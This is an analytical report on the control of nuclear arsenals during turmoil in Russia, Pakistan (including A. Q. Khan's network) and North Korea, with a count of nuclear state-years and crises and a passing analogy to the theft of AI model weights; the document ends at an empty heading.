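Ramberg considers three ways a struggle over Putin's future could become a nuclear crisis. He worries least about a palace coup, because generals or security chiefs who removed Putin would probably keep the arsenal under the existing system, as long as they stayed united. He puts the chance that rogue units or a private army could capture and detonate a weapon at "exceedingly low, but not zero". He is most concerned that Putin himself might use nuclear weapons if he faced defeat in Ukraine or serious unrest at home.

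Ramberg's ranking is reasonable for the risk of a nuclear explosion. For the risk of a leak, the palace coup deserves more attention than he gives it, because his reassuring view of it assumes that the plotters stay united. The generals of 1993 united only after a night of hesitation, and it helped that Rutskoi's side was losing.

He also criticises the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy and the American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of February 2023 for not discussing the danger of turmoil inside Russia. He wants the American president to take part in simulations of such a crisis, and a team of sceptics to challenge planners' assumptions.

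Sokov identified a weakness that Russia could fix by itself. The prime minister is next in line if the president dies or is isolated, but he has no launch console. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist on nuclear policy, proposed giving him the chief of the General Staff's console. The government had not done so when Sokov wrote in 2013.

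## Pakistan since 1988: coups, militant attacks and the sale of designs

Pakistan has had four military coups, but only the last, in October 1999, came after the country could build nuclear weapons. The army already held the weapons, so the coup barely changed their custody. The scientist A. Q. Khan ran the worst known leak of nuclear designs from any country, which began about twelve years before that coup and continued for about four years after it.

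### When Pakistan got the bomb

Feroz Hassan Khan's chapter on Pakistan in Sokolski and Tertrais lists coups in 1958, 1969, 1977 and 1999. Pakistan had no nuclear weapons programme at the time of the first two. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started one in January 1972 and made it a national priority after India's nuclear test in 1974. When General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977, uranium enrichment had barely begun, so Zia took over laboratories and building sites but no weapons.

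By August 1988 Pakistan had enough bomb material to assemble a few devices at short notice, and a bomber or transport aircraft could have delivered one. It did not test a device until 1998. For a count of state-years, 1988 is a better starting point than the public tests, because starting with the tests would leave out ten years in which somebody could have stolen material or designs.

Official statements from the time do not establish when Pakistan first had a nuclear device. Zia secretly promised President Ronald Reagan that Pakistan would not test a device, enrich uranium to weapons grade, shape its stocks into bomb cores or pass technology to anyone else. Pakistan's leaders agreed on the same limits again in 1989. That June the new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, told the US Congress that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Feroz Khan writes that Pakistan nevertheless kept producing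 bomb material, and that the only real restraint was on testing.

### From Zia's death to the handover of 1993

Zia was both president and army chief, and he made the decisions about the nuclear programme himself. On 17 August 1988 his plane crashed minutes after take-off, killing him and much of the military leadership. The cause is still unknown. The army's vice-chief, Mirza Aslam Beg, had been at the same tank demonstration as Zia but flew home in another aircraft.

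Beg could have declared martial law, but he allowed the constitutional succession, and the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, became president. Ishaq Khan, a veteran civil servant, had helped oversee the nuclear programme since the 1970s and now took charge of it with Beg's support.

Feroz Khan says the army had a system to prevent a loss of control. Giles thinks it was more a default than a plan, which seems right. The handover went smoothly largely because the two men best placed to take over were not on Zia's plane.

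Benazir Bhutto won the election that November. Beg offered her the army's backing if she kept Ishaq Khan as president, kept the foreign minister, left Zia's family alone and stayed out of the army's internal affairs. She later complained that the president and the army never told her everything about the nuclear programme, but Beg told Feroz Khan that the programme's two leading scientists had briefed her in full. Feroz Khan says the president and the army chief stopped trusting her in June 1989, when she accepted a briefing on Pakistan's programme from the director of the CIA. Giles objects that this does not explain why she had no access to the Kahuta enrichment plant before then. He also notes that Ishaq Khan kept the secret files throughout the first term of her successor, Nawaz Sharif.

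In July 1993, the army chief, Abdul Waheed, pressed Ishaq Khan and Sharif to resign after they had feuded for months. Ishaq Khan did not trust the caretaker government that would follow, so he gave Waheed responsibility for the weapons programme and all its documents. These went to a directorate at army headquarters under Major General Ziauddin. The army kept the documents even after Bhutto and Sharif each returned to office in the following years.

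### The coup of October 1999

In October 1998 Sharif forced out the army chief and appointed Pervez Musharraf. Musharraf soon created the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), a military staff that dealt only with nuclear weapons, and General Khalid Kidwai became its head that December. In April 1999 Musharraf proposed placing a National Command Authority above the SPD. The prime minister would chair one committee on the use of the weapons and another on their development. The SPD would be the secretariat, and the army, navy and air force would each train and administer their own nuclear units. Sharif agreed in principle but asked his foreign minister to study the plan. He had long feared that the army would gain too large a role in national security.

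On 12 October Sharif dismissed Musharraf, who was flying home from Sri Lanka, and the army overthrew Sharif the same day. This was severe turmoil, since an armed force removed the government, but custody of the weapons hardly changed. Kidwai stayed at the SPD and the same officers kept guarding the stores. Farley writes in 19FortyFive that the lines of authority over the weapons "remained unchallenged", because the man who took over the state already commanded the army.

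The 1999 coup changed formal authority over the use of nuclear weapons more than it changed actual control. An Islamabad newspaper had reported that April that the prime minister had the final say over a launch. In Defense News' *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999), Todd Sechser, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that without coded locks on the weapons this authority was only symbolic. The coup therefore took from Sharif a power the army could probably have ignored anyway. Pakistan formally established the National Command Authority in February 2000, and Musharraf chaired it while he was president.

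The army came closer to splitting that day than the result suggests. Sharif had chosen Ziauddin to replace Musharraf. Ziauddin had received the nuclear files in 1993 and by 1999 ran the main intelligence agency. For a few hours two men claimed to be army chief, and both knew the nuclear programme well. The senior commanders sided with Musharraf almost at once. If some had obeyed Ziauddin, the SPD's officers would have had to decide which chief to follow, much as the generals in Moscow had to choose between two presidents in 1993.

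### How safe were the weapons?

Feroz Khan concludes that there has never been a "terrifying moment" when Pakistan was in danger of losing control of its arsenal. He joined the nuclear directorate at army headquarters in November 1993 and later served in the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), so he knows the system from the inside but also has a stake in its reputation.

Feroz Khan argues that Pakistan's rulers disagreed about almost everything except the bomb, and that each one continued the programme where the last had left it, even when he had just overthrown or imprisoned his predecessor. Khan also points to the ten-month military standoff with India in 2001 and 2002, when he says the National Command Authority allowed no nuclear deployments or threats. This is hard to reconcile with his next sentence, which says that the Strategic Plans Division dispersed nuclear assets into silos. He also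 cites Musharraf's resignation in 2008, when the command system passed to an elected government without trouble.

Feaver agrees that Pakistan has had no publicly known close call like those in France, China or the Soviet Union, but he warns that outsiders may not know enough to judge. He cites a 2011 American magazine report that Pakistan moved warheads in unmarked vans without armed escorts. If that is true, the army relied on secrecy to protect the weapons on the road, and any driver or clerk who knew the route could have leaked it.

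The more serious reply is that all of Feroz Khan's evidence comes from crises in which the army stayed united. Sechser wrote a month after the 1999 coup that such unity was rare. He argued that in most power struggles, rival factions would probably fight over the arsenal, and the rush to seize warheads could cause an accident. Sokolski mentions the same fear in his preface, that the army might split or that one faction might take some of the weapons and hold the rest of the army hostage.

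The army has shown signs of division. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, commenting on the case in Sokolski and Tertrais, recall that in 1995 the army arrested 40 officers over a coup plot led by a major general with alleged ties to Islamist groups. In 2011 it arrested a brigadier on similar suspicions. Pauly and Sagan ask what would happen if radical officers replaced the army chief. The arrangement that kept the weapons away from quarrelling politicians would then give the plotters the whole arsenal. The army acted in time in both cases, which is reassuring about its internal policing but doesn't show how the SPD would behave in a real split.

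Individual guards are another concern. In January 2011 a bodyguard of the governor of Punjab murdered him for opposing the blasphemy law, and insiders took part in two attempts to kill Musharraf in 2003. The SPD screens its staff more carefully, using methods partly learned from the United States, but Pauly and Sagan found no evidence on how well the screening works.

### Attacks on bases

Militant violence rose sharply after July 2007, when the army stormed the Red Mosque, a radical stronghold in Islamabad. That December, militants in the tribal areas formed the Pakistani Taliban. Over the next five years there were several attacks on military sites, some of which people have linked to nuclear weapons:

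| Date | Site | How far the attackers got |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | Sargodha air base | A suicide bomber hit an air force bus outside the base |
| December 2007 | Kamra air base | A suicide bomber hit a bus carrying children of air force staff |
| August 2008 | Wah ordnance factories | Two suicide bombers struck at the gates as workers were leaving |
| October 2009 | Army headquarters, Rawalpindi | Gunmen got inside and took hostages |
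| May 2011 | Mehran naval air base, Karachi | Gunmen got inside and destroyed two surveillance aircraft |
| August 2012 | Minhas air base, Kamra | Gunmen got inside and hit at least one aircraft |

In 2009 Shaun Gregory, a British specialist on Pakistan's security, described the attacks at Sargodha, Kamra and Wah as attacks on nuclear facilities, because he believed that Pakistan stored or assembled weapons there. Pakistan's military spokesman denied that it kept any at those sites. Pakistan keeps the locations of its weapons secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question. It matters little for these three attacks, because bombers who blow themselves up beside a bus or at a factory gate are trying to kill people and could not have taken a warhead even if one had been there.

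The later raids are more worrying because they showed that a small group could get past the outer defences of a major base, perhaps with help from someone inside. At Mehran, a handful of gunmen held out for most of a night and the following morning. The base is about 15 miles from Masroor, an air base where some analysts thought Pakistan kept nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that the attackers at any of these sites reached a warhead or were looking for one. Nuclear stores have their own guards, and by 2012 the SPD's security division had about 20,000 troops.

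Pakistani officials have sometimes exaggerated how safe the country's nuclear weapons are. In June 2011, two weeks after the Mehran raid, the interior minister said they were "200 percent safe".

Pauly and Sagan worry more about weapons leaving their stores. A terrorist attack on India could cause a crisis in which Pakistan's army scatters its warheads on mobile launchers to protect them from an Indian strike. Militants who could never break into a bunker might therefore still cause the army to move weapons out of it. Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles add to the danger because the army may feel pressure to let commanders near the front decide when to fire them.

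### The A. Q. Khan network

The leak that did happen came through A. Q. Khan, not through an attack on a base. Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He brought home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave him his own enrichment project, with open-ended funding and direct access to Bhutto.

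Other countries restricted exports of the parts he needed, so he bought them secretly through middlemen and front companies. The government helped by removing bureaucratic checks and letting shipments pass through the country in secret. The network was well suited to selling as well, and it found at least three customers:

- Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency that its dealings with the network began in 1987, and they lasted until at least 1995.
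- North Korea received centrifuges and designs for them, probably from the 1990s.
- Libya ordered equipment for an entire enrichment plant from about 1997, and it also received drawings for a nuclear warhead.

In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over the warhead drawings. Analysts traced the drawings to a Chinese design from the 1960s, generally thought to be the one China fired on a missile across its own territory in October 1966. In February 2004 A. Q. Khan, whose network had been selling for about 16 years, confessed on television, and Musharraf pardoned him.

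Investigators later found digital warhead designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked for the network. Some were for more advanced weapons than the one in the Libyan drawings, and small enough to fit on missiles that Iran and North Korea had. The Swiss government destroyed many of the family's files, but nobody could establish whether other people had copies. It would be similarly hard to establish whether other people had copies of stolen model weights.

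### What turmoil had to do with it

The sales did not depend on a coup or a collapse. They began while Zia was firmly in control, continued through four changes of elected government, and were still going on after Musharraf's coup put one man in charge of both the state and the army.

Feroz Khan writes that political conflict played a part. In his account, the network turned from buying to selling between 1993 and 1999, when the president, the prime minister, the judges and the army were fighting for power. The scientists could go directly to the president, the prime minister or the army chief, and none of the three had full authority over them. This may explain why the business grew in the 1990s, but not how it started. Giles points out that Iran's dealings date from 1987, when Zia was still in power. Sales to Libya continued for more than three years after the National Command Authority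 was created, although Feroz Khan presents the new system as the solution.

How much the army knew is still disputed. Kidwai admitted in 2006 that the state had failed to supervise A. Q. Khan, but he denied that it was complicit. A. Q. Khan claimed that army leaders knew about and materially supported his laboratory's help to Iran and North Korea. He had a motive to spread the blame, since many Pakistanis thought that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat to protect the army. Kidwai's agency ran the inquiry, which could have implicated its own service. Pakistan shared the findings and sent centrifuge samples to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it never let foreign investigators question A. Q. Khan directly.

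Giles finds it hard to believe that the army did not know about the sales. The army had helped coordinate the programme since 1988 and held the files from 1993. Feroz Khan himself says that the inquiry led to the arrest of several military officials, and that politicians and civil servants had also profited. Some officers almost certainly knew. It is less clear that any government decided to sell the technology, and the answer may differ from one customer to another. If leaders approved some of the sales, those were deliberate transfers between states and are weak evidence of how a state loses control of its secrets, though Iran, North Korea and Libya got the designs whether or not leaders approved.

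There was at least one other lapse. Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden. Retired generals belonged to the Islamic charity Mahmood ran. Giles argues that if the army did not know what Mahmood was doing either, its claim that it firmly controlled the programme is hard to accept.

### The riots of May 2023

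On 9 May 2023, the arrest of Imran Khan, a former prime minister, set off riots against the army. A crowd ransacked the Lahore corps commander's residence, and the commander lost his post, according to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026). The army later said it had dismissed three officers, including a lieutenant general, for failing to protect its property.

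No public evidence suggests that the rioters approached a nuclear site. The riots count as broad turmoil because they were large and violent but did not become an organised armed challenge to the government. A crowd got into a senior general's house while his troops held back, and some of the officers may have sympathised with Imran Khan.

### A new nuclear command

Pakistan changed its nuclear command two and a half years later. The president approved the *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* on 13 November, and it took effect at once (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025). It made the army chief, Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, with authority over the navy and air force. It also created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, bringing the three services' nuclear units under one headquarters. South Asian Voices, a publication of the Stimson Center in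 Washington, calls this the first major change in the organisation of the nuclear forces since 2000.

The prime minister appoints the commander of the National Strategic Command for three years, but only on the army chief's recommendation. The Express Tribune reports that the courts cannot review an extension of the term. Under a bill published by the National Assembly of Pakistan, the commander remains an army general while in the post. The first commander, Aamer Raza, took the post on 24 July 2026, according to Geo News' *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command* (2026). Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?* reports that he had never served in the SPD or the army's strategic forces. Kidwai, by contrast, ran the SPD for well over a decade.

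Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment has moved. The Wire, an Indian news site, argues that it gives all nuclear authority to Munir. A commentary in Asia Times calls the new post "organizational housekeeping" and says that civilians still make the final decision. On paper that is correct, because the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. But Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that Munir will have full command of the SPD, which manages the stockpile. Pakistan's National Assembly, the lower house, has also passed a bill, the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), that would replace the abolished post of joint chiefs chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 law on nuclear command. Even before 2025, few people thought that a prime minister could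 overrule the army on nuclear weapons, so the amendment mostly makes an existing arrangement official.

Supporters of the 2025 law say a single chain of command will make it harder for a military programme to escape supervision, which is a fair point given A. Q. Khan's sale of designs. The law may also prevent a repeat of the October 1999 coup. EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, reports that removing the chief of defence forces now takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, so a prime minister can no longer create a rival army chief simply by dismissing the old one. The law offers less protection if the generals turn against one another. Before 2025 each service had its own strategic command, and the SPD coordinated them under a joint headquarters. Now one army general commands all the nuclear units and reports to the army chief, so a faction that captured the chief's office would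 have a claim to the entire arsenal.

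## North Korea: feared successions and collapses that did not come

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Outsiders warned of a collapse both times and on several other occasions. The regime is still in place, and no faction is known to have fought over its nuclear weapons.

North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006, so the 1990s predictions of its collapse are weak evidence of how it would control an arsenal. But they do show how well experts can judge whether a secretive government will survive, and any forecast about stolen weights also depends on that judgement.

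### The forecasts of the 1990s

Kim Il Sung, the state's founder, died in July 1994. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy*, a 2010 article by the political scientists Byman and Lind, describes how talk of collapse grew when his less charismatic son, Kim Jong Il, took over. It grew again after a famine in 1996 and 1997 killed more than a million people. In 1994 some officials in the Clinton administration reportedly agreed to supply North Korea with nuclear power reactors because they thought the state would collapse before the United States had to deliver them.

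Kim Jong Il had been his father's chosen heir for 14 years, and the succession went quietly. *Can the United States Cause the Collapse of North Korea?* (2017), a blog's reprint of a 1999 Council on Foreign Relations paper, notes that he had overseen the appointment of all major military leaders since 1993. He waited more than three years to become head of the party, and the paper found no evidence of significant opposition in that time.

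Few forecasters gave odds. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Pyongyang's Advantage* said in February 1996 that North Korea could implode the following week or muddle through for another five or six years. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Future Of N. Korea In Peril, Agency Says*, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency said that year that the likelihood of North Korea still existing "in its current state" in 15 years was "low-to-moderate". Kim Jong Il was still in charge 15 years later.

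The best-documented forecast comes from a panel that the CIA convened in 1997, which included a former deputy director of the agency and specialists from universities and research institutes. The CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998) reports that their estimates of how long the country could carry on as it was ranged from two years to ten, and that most doubted it could do so for more than five. Factories were running at less than 15 per cent of capacity. The grain harvest was 2.9 million tons, but minimal rations required 4.5 million. The panel thought that only major reform could stop the decline, and that Kim would refuse it because opening the country would threaten his control.

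The same report lists reasons the regime might survive. Nobody seemed able to challenge Kim, and North Korea's neighbours feared a collapse enough to keep sending aid. Some panellists thought the country needed only about $300 million more a year in hard currency to cover food and other critical items. This part of the report has proved much more accurate than the five-year estimate.

*North Korea's Collapse?* (Wampler, 2006), an introduction to the declassified documents, says the panel concluded that collapse was likely within five years. That is a little stronger than the report, which says it is not meant as a prediction and gives no probability. But even the longest estimate, ten years, passed long ago without a collapse.

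Other American officials were more cautious. A briefing for President Clinton in April 1996 said the regime's survival was not seriously threatened in the near term. At a State Department meeting of experts in July 1997, nobody expected an imminent collapse, though most thought the regime's long-term prospects were poor. But David Straub, a former American diplomat, remembered visitors to the embassy in Tokyo who predicted the regime would last anywhere from a few months to two years.

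Later warnings were often too vague to be proved wrong. In 2000 the CIA's director, George Tenet, said sudden and radical change "could come at any time". Three years later the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said North Korea was "teetering on the edge of economic collapse".

Many of these forecasters had just watched communist governments fall in Eastern Europe, and they expected economic failure to bring down North Korea's too. Lind has pointed out that few analysts in the 1980s foresaw how East Germany would end. The later predictions of a North Korean collapse were also wrong, and this record is a good reason to start from base rates.

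### Four scares since the first nuclear test

In August 2008 Kim Jong Il had a stroke, and the next month he missed the parade for the state's sixtieth anniversary. Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at RAND, says the news shocked foreign governments into planning for a collapse (*The Security Challenges of North Korean Collapse*, 38 North's 2011 interview with him and Lind). Kim recovered well enough to rule for another three years.

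Byman and Lind, writing during that period, thought a revolution or coup was unlikely, but they warned that the regime had not prepared properly for Kim's death. If he died abruptly, they argued, rivals might contest the succession and the regime could collapse, though they gave no probabilities.

Kim Jong Il's youngest son, Kim Jong Un, first appeared in public as the likely heir in September 2010. In December 2011 US Army officials and their advisers in Washington worked through a North Korean collapse as one of three nightmare scenarios, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday war games*. Kim Jong Il died that month. His son, still in his twenties, became supreme commander of the armed forces within two weeks, and outsiders saw no sign of a struggle. Kim Jong Un had spent about 15 months in public life, while his father had been heir for 14 years. Long preparation evidently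 mattered less than Byman and Lind had thought, at least when the family had agreed on a candidate.

In December 2013 Kim Jong Un had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, whom many outsiders had regarded as the country's second most powerful man, arrested and executed. State media accused Jang of plotting a coup, but the regime had a strong motive to invent the charge. In the March 2014 report *If Deterrence Fails*, Cronin saw signs of greater internal instability since Kim's succession and thought they had made a sudden change more likely. No revolt followed. The execution counts only as broad turmoil, because there is no public evidence of an armed challenge. It may have made Kim safer by removing his most plausible rival.

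The last scare was in April 2020, when Kim missed the celebration of his grandfather's birthday, the most important day in the North Korean calendar. American news organisations reported that he might be gravely ill after surgery. Ji Seong-ho, a defector who had just won a seat in South Korea's parliament, said he was 99 per cent sure that Kim was dead. The South Korean government said throughout, correctly, that it saw nothing unusual. North Korean state media then showed Kim opening a fertiliser factory on 1 May, and Ji apologised.

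For about three weeks, though, the public outside North Korea could not tell whether the man in charge of its nuclear weapons was alive. If there had been a short power struggle in those weeks, outsiders might not have found out.

### How a succession could put the weapons at risk

In *Preparing for North Korea's Collapse*, Spangler (2016) expects that a leader's sudden death or assassination would probably start a fight between factions. Byman and Lind explain that the fight could spread because the security forces may not know whose orders to follow if the elite splits.

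The regime's protection against coups could make a contested succession worse. Byman and Lind describe several security agencies that watch the elite, the army and one another, and report to the leader through separate channels. In 2010 the Guard Command, which protects the leader, had about 50,000 men, and the Pyongyang Defense Command had about 70,000. Both had tanks and artillery. Rivalry between these organisations makes it hard for any of them to move against the leader while he is alive, but after his death they could fight for competing heirs.

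Bennett told 38 North that officials might rally military units behind them and that regional warlords could compete for territory and resources. A commander with a nuclear weapon could use it to threaten his rivals. Even if he could not detonate it, he could sell it, or offer it to China or the United States in return for safety.

No commander in North Korea is known to have tried this. The country's known nuclear exports came from a government in firm control, which sold nuclear technology to Syria under Kim Jong Il. Like A. Q. Khan's first sales from Pakistan, these exports did not require a coup.

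### Planning for a collapse

In January 2009, five months after the stroke, Paul Stares and Joel Wit published a report on sudden change in North Korea for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group. They considered a managed succession, a contested one and a failed one that ended in collapse. They estimated that dealing with internal instability would take about 460,000 troops, according to a Korea Times article quoted in NK Econ Watch's *CFR* (2009).

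Bennett and Lind (2011), in *The Collapse of North Korea*, made a more detailed calculation. They assumed an unusually gentle collapse, in which the elite flees instead of fighting, the army dissolves, and what remains of the security forces cooperates with foreign troops. Both authors thought that a more violent collapse was quite plausible. They chose the gentle version to show that even the best case would be extremely demanding. Lind, in *Preparing for North Korean Collapse*, a briefing written after Kim Jong Il's death, sets out the results:

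| Mission | Soldiers needed |
|---|---|
| Policing, relief and control of roads | 180,000–312,000 |
| Border control | 24,000 |
| Securing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | 3,000–10,000 |
| Disarming the North Korean army | 49,000 |
| Combat and deterrence | 7,000–10,500 |
| Total | 263,000–405,500 |

Bennett and Lind based the largest item on past operations, which needed between about 4 and 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, depending on how much resistance they met. They chose 13, which gives about 312,000 soldiers for a population of 24 million. The lower figure of 180,000 assumes that the troops stabilise the country one strip at a time, starting from the south.

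The same ratio explains most of the difference between the studies. The figure of 460,000 is 20 soldiers per 1,000 people for a population of 23 million. Brookings' *North Korea collapse scenarios* arrives at 500,000, also 20 per 1,000, for a population of just under 25 million. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different expectations of resistance, and nobody could know how much there would be.

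The search for weapons is the hardest part to plan, though it needs at most about 2.5 per cent of the soldiers in Bennett and Lind's estimate. They divided the search into four tasks: stopping ships, aircraft and traffic that might carry weapons out of the country, watching known sites for looters, raiding the most important sites, and later searching the rest. Their figure of 3,000 to 10,000 soldiers covers only the raids. Lind admitted that outsiders did not know how many sites there were or where they were, and there may be thousands of tunnels to search. The weapons are more likely to be taken across a border the longer they stay unguarded.

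Bennett returned to the subject in 2013 with RAND's *Preparing for the Possibility of a North Korean Collapse*, this time expecting considerable violence. One of his scenarios begins with Kim Jong Un being assassinated without a clear successor. Bennett saw a "reasonable probability" that North Korean totalitarianism would end "in the foreseeable future". The Nautilus Institute's *Thinking About The Thinkable* replied that there was also a reasonable probability that it would not. The reply is fair, because Bennett gave no numerical probability or date, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

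These studies are more useful for planning than for forecasting. A government can sensibly prepare for an unlikely disaster, a point Lind made while acknowledging that the Kims might last for decades. The troops would be hard to find, though. Lind expected most of them to come from South Korea, whose armed forces Bennett thought might shrink to about 400,000 by 2025. China might also send soldiers into North Korea, but in 2011 it was refusing to discuss joint plans, partly to avoid offending the North Korean government. Chinese and American troops could therefore meet while racing to the same weapons store.

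### Why the regime has lasted

Byman and Lind say the regime uses methods that have kept other dictators in power, but applies them more thoroughly. It allows no independent organisations in which opponents could meet. Informers report on neighbours and colleagues, and the state can punish a suspect's parents, children and cousins as well as the suspect. This helps to explain why the famine did not cause an uprising.

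The regime also favoured the people who could have overthrown it. Byman and Lind estimate that between 200 and 5,000 officials and officers have real influence over who rules. The state gives them better food, housing in the capital and imported luxuries, and during the famine it pushed the shortages onto people it considered disloyal. Foreign aid helped pay for this. By 2010 North Korea had used its nuclear programme to obtain more than $6 billion from countries including the United States and South Korea.

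The weapons also have a domestic purpose in this account. They give prestige to an army with old tanks and hungry soldiers, which makes its officers more likely to support the leader. If so, the arsenal has reduced the chance of a coup that would endanger it.

As the article acknowledges, informer networks and rewards for supporters may be signs of a regime's strength as much as causes of it, because strong regimes are better able to maintain them. The theory is also less informative about a leader's death, when the officials who depended on him have to find someone else to protect them.

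More recent studies still emphasise the regime's resilience. *Why North Korea Survives* (Greitens, Persuasion, 2024) points out that it outlasted the fall of communism in the 1990s and the waves of democratisation that followed. The article adds that few other autocracies restrict emigration as severely, because the North Korean government sees exiles as a security threat. These restrictions also make it difficult for a weapons scientist to leave with designs, but that obstacle would quickly disappear if border controls broke down.

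### The 2022 law on nuclear forces

North Korea's parliament adopted a new law on nuclear weapons in September 2022. It gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, the power to make all decisions about their use, assisted by a nuclear command whose members he appoints. If an attack endangers the command system, the law requires the nuclear forces to strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. The law also allows a nuclear strike if an attack on the leadership seems imminent.

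The automatic strike is meant to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war. It is an extreme way to make sure that weapons always fire when they should. It need not involve a machine, since officers with standing orders could carry it out. Either way, unless the threat is a bluff, somebody other than Kim must be able to fire when he is dead or out of reach. Outsiders do not know who that is or what safeguards apply.

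The automatic strike depends on a hostile attack, so Kim's death from a heart attack should not trigger it. But the officers responsible might struggle to tell the difference. If plotters killed Kim and cut his communications, as the Soviet plotters cut Gorbachev's in 1991, a missile commander would know only that he had lost contact with headquarters. He might suspect a foreign strike, and the plotters might encourage him to think so to hide what they had done.

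The law also makes the raids that Bennett and Lind described more dangerous. Foreign troops landing at a nuclear site to stop a theft would look much like the attack that the law requires North Korean forces to answer. Bennett and Lind assumed that security forces would cooperate, but if even one missile unit didn't, the raid could start a nuclear war.

The law is stricter about custody. It requires measures to prevent leaks of weapons, technology and nuclear material, and it bans their transfer to other countries. A stable government could enforce those rules, though North Korea's history with Syria raises doubts that it would always want to. In a leaderless period, enforcement would depend on the guards, and the law does not name a deputy to give them orders.

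### The next succession

South Korea's National Intelligence Service believes that Kim has chosen his daughter, Kim Ju Ae, who is about 13, to succeed him. IBTimes Australia's *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Ju Ae Emerges as North Korea's Likely Heir* reports that the agency said in 2024 that she was in training for the role. In February 2026 it told lawmakers that she was at the stage of being internally appointed, and on 1 September it said that she had in effect been designated. This year state media have shown her firing a pistol and driving a tank.

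North Korea has not confirmed any of this, or even her name. Some South Korean lawmakers think it is too early to call her the heir, since Kim is only 42. The agency is also still trying to find out whether he has a son, according to ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026), so it apparently cannot establish how many children he has.

An early start could make the succession smoother if Kim lives for another 20 years. If he died soon, the heir would be a child and would need a regent. HNGN's *Kim Jong Un's Daughter Kim Ju Ae Seen as Heir* (2026) suggests that Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, could fill that role, but the intelligence service told lawmakers in April that she has no independent power. She would need the generals' support, and if they disagreed about her, they would also disagree about who could give orders to the nuclear forces.

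## How often nuclear-armed states have fallen into severe turmoil

At least three writers have counted the nuclear-armed states that went through a coup or a comparable crisis, and their totals range from four to six of the nine. None calculated a yearly rate, which a forecaster needs.

### Three published counts

The four countries Tertrais counts, in Sokolski and Tertrais, are France, China, Pakistan, and the Soviet Union with its successor Russia. He lists ten upheavals to show how unstable these countries were. Three of the ten happened before the country had nuclear weapons: the Pakistani coups of 1958 and 1977, and the French crisis of 1958 that brought de Gaulle back to power. The total is still four without them, because France and Pakistan each also had a crisis after getting nuclear weapons. But using all ten upheavals to calculate how often nuclear-armed states have crises would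 give too high a figure.

Tobey found that six of the nine nuclear-armed states had coups or other regime change in the century before 2012. That period suits his aim of showing that even powerful countries are less stable than they look, but it is too long for estimating an annual rate for nuclear-armed states. It includes the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Chinese revolution of 1949, and Tobey admits that some of the changes happened before the states had nuclear weapons. He also says that two nuclear-armed states had coups in the 25 years before he wrote. Nine states over 25 years make at most 225 state-years, so his figures imply a rate of about 0.9 per cent per state per year, or slightly more because some of the nine got their weapons partway through.

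Robert Farley's survey in 19FortyFive covers only events after each state acquired nuclear weapons. He finds that five of the nine nuclear-armed states have had a violent domestic incident in that time, the exceptions being Britain, Israel, North Korea and India. But he counts incidents broadly, including Lin Biao's alleged plot against Mao in 1971, a failed conspiracy by Pakistani officers in 1995 and the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

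### Counting the state-years

Wellerstein's encyclopedia entry *Proliferation, Nuclear* gives the year of each country's first nuclear test, which is the simplest date to start counting its years as a nuclear-armed state. Israel has never announced a test, but Bunk, an American history website, gives 1967 as the year it crossed the nuclear threshold. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts ten states that have acquired deliverable nuclear weapons, which are the present nine and South Africa. South Africa adds about ten state-years and no severe episode.

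Subtracting each starting year from 2025 gives the following count:

| State | Counted from | State-years to end of 2025 | Severe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 80 | None |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 76 | 1990–91, 1993, 2023 |
| Britain | 1952 | 73 | None |
| France | 1960 | 65 | 1961 |
| China | 1964 | 61 | 1966 |
| Israel | 1967 | 58 | None |
| India | 1998 | 27 | None |
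| Pakistan | 1998 | 27 | 1999 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 19 | None |
| South Africa | About 1980 | 10 | None |
| Total | | 496 | 6 |

The start dates for India and Pakistan are the most debatable. The table uses 1998 for both because they then tested openly as nuclear powers. But India exploded a device in 1974, which it called peaceful, and 1988 is the better date for Pakistan if the concern is theft. Using the earlier dates would add 34 state-years, for a total of 530, but no severe episodes.

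The Carnegie Endowment (1999) reported in November, citing American government sources, that the two countries had started putting nuclear devices on missiles. Someone who counted only weapons ready for use might therefore start Pakistan's exposure later, in late 1999, and leave out the coup that October.

Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan are not in the table, although they had Soviet weapons on their territory after the breakup. They would add at most 15 state-years between them.

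### The six episodes

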